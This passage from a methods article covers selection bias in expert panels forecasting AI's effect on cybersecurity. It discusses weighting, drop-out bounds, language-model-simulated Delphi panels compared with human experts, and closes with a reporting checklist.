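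Organisers sometimes weight responses by the characteristics they know, such as age, country or job. This helps only if those characteristics are related both to taking part and to the forecasts. The profession's true mix of jobs may also be unknown. *Worse Than Spam* notes that no systematic source of demographic data exists for software developers, and official American figures for the size of the cybersecurity workforce vary roughly twentyfold depending on the definition.

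Weights based on concern are also inaccurate if the organisers measured concern after the briefing. Some people may have become worried only because they read it, and the organisers would then be correcting for an effect of the briefing as if it were a fault in recruitment.

If some panel members are worried because they have tested the latest models, giving them a weight of 0.3 discards some of the panel's best information. An organiser who wants to describe the profession's views should weight the responses, but one who wants the best prediction may prefer to report the groups separately and examine each group's reasons.

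### How far missing answers could move a result

When organisers know nothing about the people who dropped out, they can still calculate how much difference the missing answers could make. In the survey by Potter and colleagues, 34 of the 129 people who opened it finished, and the two-year score for the balance between attackers (0) and defenders (100) averaged 34.2. Treat that as the mean of the 34 who finished. If the other 95 had all answered 0, or all answered 100, the mean for everyone who opened the survey would have been

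lowest: (34 × 34.2 + 95 × 0) / 129 = 9

highest: (34 × 34.2 + 95 × 100) / 129 = 83

The result for all 129 could therefore be anywhere from an overwhelming advantage for attackers to a large one for defenders. On a scale from 0 to 100, the width of this range always equals the percentage of people who did not finish, which is 74 here. If 90% had finished, the range would have been 10 points wide.

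Nobody believes that all 95 would have given the same extreme answer, so it is more useful to ask how different they would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For the mean of all 129 to reach parity, at 50, the non-finishers would have to average

(129 × 50 − 34 × 34.2) / 95 ≈ 56

That is about 21 points above the average for people who finished. A gap that large is possible, since individual answers had a standard deviation of 25.3 points, but it would require the typical non-finisher to expect AI to help defenders slightly more than attackers. A much smaller gap would change the five-year result. Its mean was 43.6, so non-finishers averaging 52 would bring it to parity.

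Readers who find the full range too pessimistic can limit how far the non-finishers' average may differ from the finishers'. If the two averages are within 10 points of each other, the two-year mean for all 129 lies between 27 and 42, and attackers keep their advantage. The 10-point limit is an assumption, and readers who disagree with it can substitute another.

The calculation uses 34 respondents, but the number of answers varied between questions. This one had 35, so at least one person who answered it didn't finish the survey. Using 35 changes each of the two-year figures above by less than a point.

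A larger problem is that the 129 don't include people who ignored the forwarded email, or security experts who never received it. With the earlier invented figure of 1,000 recipients, the range for all 1,000 would run from 1 to 98. Bounds on drop-out can show that a conclusion would hold despite missing answers from people who started the survey, but they don't account for bias from contacting too narrow a group.

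### Panels simulated by language models

Recruiting experts is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with AI. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, while a simulated one takes minutes. In their method, five copies of a language model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, and go through the Delphi rounds.

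The method did well on questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz took published results from three sets of hacking and security tasks, withheld one AI agent's success rate at a time and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the rest. The estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95. Part of this success could be achieved with a simple average, since using the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79 on one of the three sets. The estimates became less accurate when the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and tasks, which suggests that the models were using that information.

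They then compared simulated panels with human experts, using answers from a workshop that Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The participants worked in two groups. For each of five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model that could solve the exercise.

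| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 panel and human group A | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel and human group A | 12.8 points |
| Human group A and human group B | 16.6 points |

The GPT-5.1 panel was 5.0 points from group A. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel must have been at least 11.6 points from group B. Lorenz and Fritz emphasise that the panel was closer to a human group than the two human groups were to each other, but it matched only one of the two expert groups. There is no evidence that group A was more accurate or more typical than group B.

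The human groups were also very small. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people for their expertise where AI and cybersecurity meet. Eleven accepted and seven provided estimates, four in group A and three in group B. By the fourth exercise, the published answers came from three people in one group, who averaged 58%, and two in the other, who both gave 33%. Group A had come to think that a model able to solve such exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that real malware development was too messy for the exercises to reveal much.

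Even perfect agreement with both groups would not have shown that the simulation represents cybersecurity experts. All 20 invited people worked on AI and security, so if they were more worried than the rest of the profession, an accurate simulation of them would also overstate the profession's concern. The models' answers may also match those of such experts because the models were trained on the same papers and blog posts the experts learned from, many written by people who think AI risk is worth writing about.

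Giving the model more varied roles probably doesn't solve this. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. So adding a simulated hospital security manager is unlikely to show what real ones think. An organiser could instruct some simulated panellists to be unconcerned about AI, but would have to decide how many and how unconcerned, which is the information the original panel lacked.

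A study that compared models with practitioners' survey answers had worse results. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran three tests with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They described the roles and backgrounds of six real professionals and asked six models to answer as those people. They also asked the models to reproduce the overall results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners and of industry surveys from 2017 to 2025.

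In the first test, the models' answers poorly matched the real professionals' answers, and the models often disagreed with one another. In the second, each model produced nearly the same distribution of answers every time, and its general shape resembled the human one, but most models gave rare answers too much weight. In the third, the simulated answers barely followed the year-to-year changes in real practitioners' answers. Across the tests, the models tended towards moderate, textbook opinions and showed less variety than people did. This is a serious defect for anyone studying selection bias, because the organisers are trying to recover that variety of opinion.

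The models in that study, which included GPT-4o and two small Llama models, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might do better. Some of the questions were also an unfair test of any model, since they asked how far the respondent's own workplace had adopted AI. Lorenz and Fritz set an easier task by giving the models the same evidence as the experts and asking for a judgement about it. A convincing test of representativeness would require the kind of human survey that simulated panels are supposed to replace, because researchers would have to put forecasting questions to a broad random sample of security professionals, keep the answers unpublished and check whether a model could predict them.

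Simulated panels are useful for testing a questionnaire, as Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend. In the human workshop, participants asked how well the victim was defended and how much time the criminals had. Murray and colleagues also had to exclude the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. A simulated run might have exposed these ambiguities beforehand at almost no cost.

### A reporting checklist

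An organiser who followed all of this advice would still have a selected panel. These items let readers judge how much that matters:

1. State the target population, the rule for who belongs to it, and any group that could not take part.
2. For each list and each role, give the number of people invited, the number who started and the number who finished.
3. Publish the invitation, the payment, the briefing and the name of every funder, and say which of these people saw before they agreed to take part.
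4. Report how concerned panellists were about AI and how much they knew about it, and when they answered those questions.
5. Split every main result by concern, with the number of people in each group. If a group is so small that readers could identify its members, combine it with a neighbouring one and say so.
6. Put weighted and unweighted results side by side, with the effective sample size, the source of the assumed population share and the results under other plausible shares.
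7. Calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the main conclusion.
8. Keep simulated answers out of the results and out of the count of experts.
9. Describe the people who answered, in the headline and the press release as well as in the methods section. "Cybersecurity experts see a 23% chance of a major attack" is wrong for the hypothetical panel of 21. An accurate version is "The 21 security specialists on our panel gave an average chance of 23%. The 14 who were already worried about AI said 30%, and the other seven said 10%."
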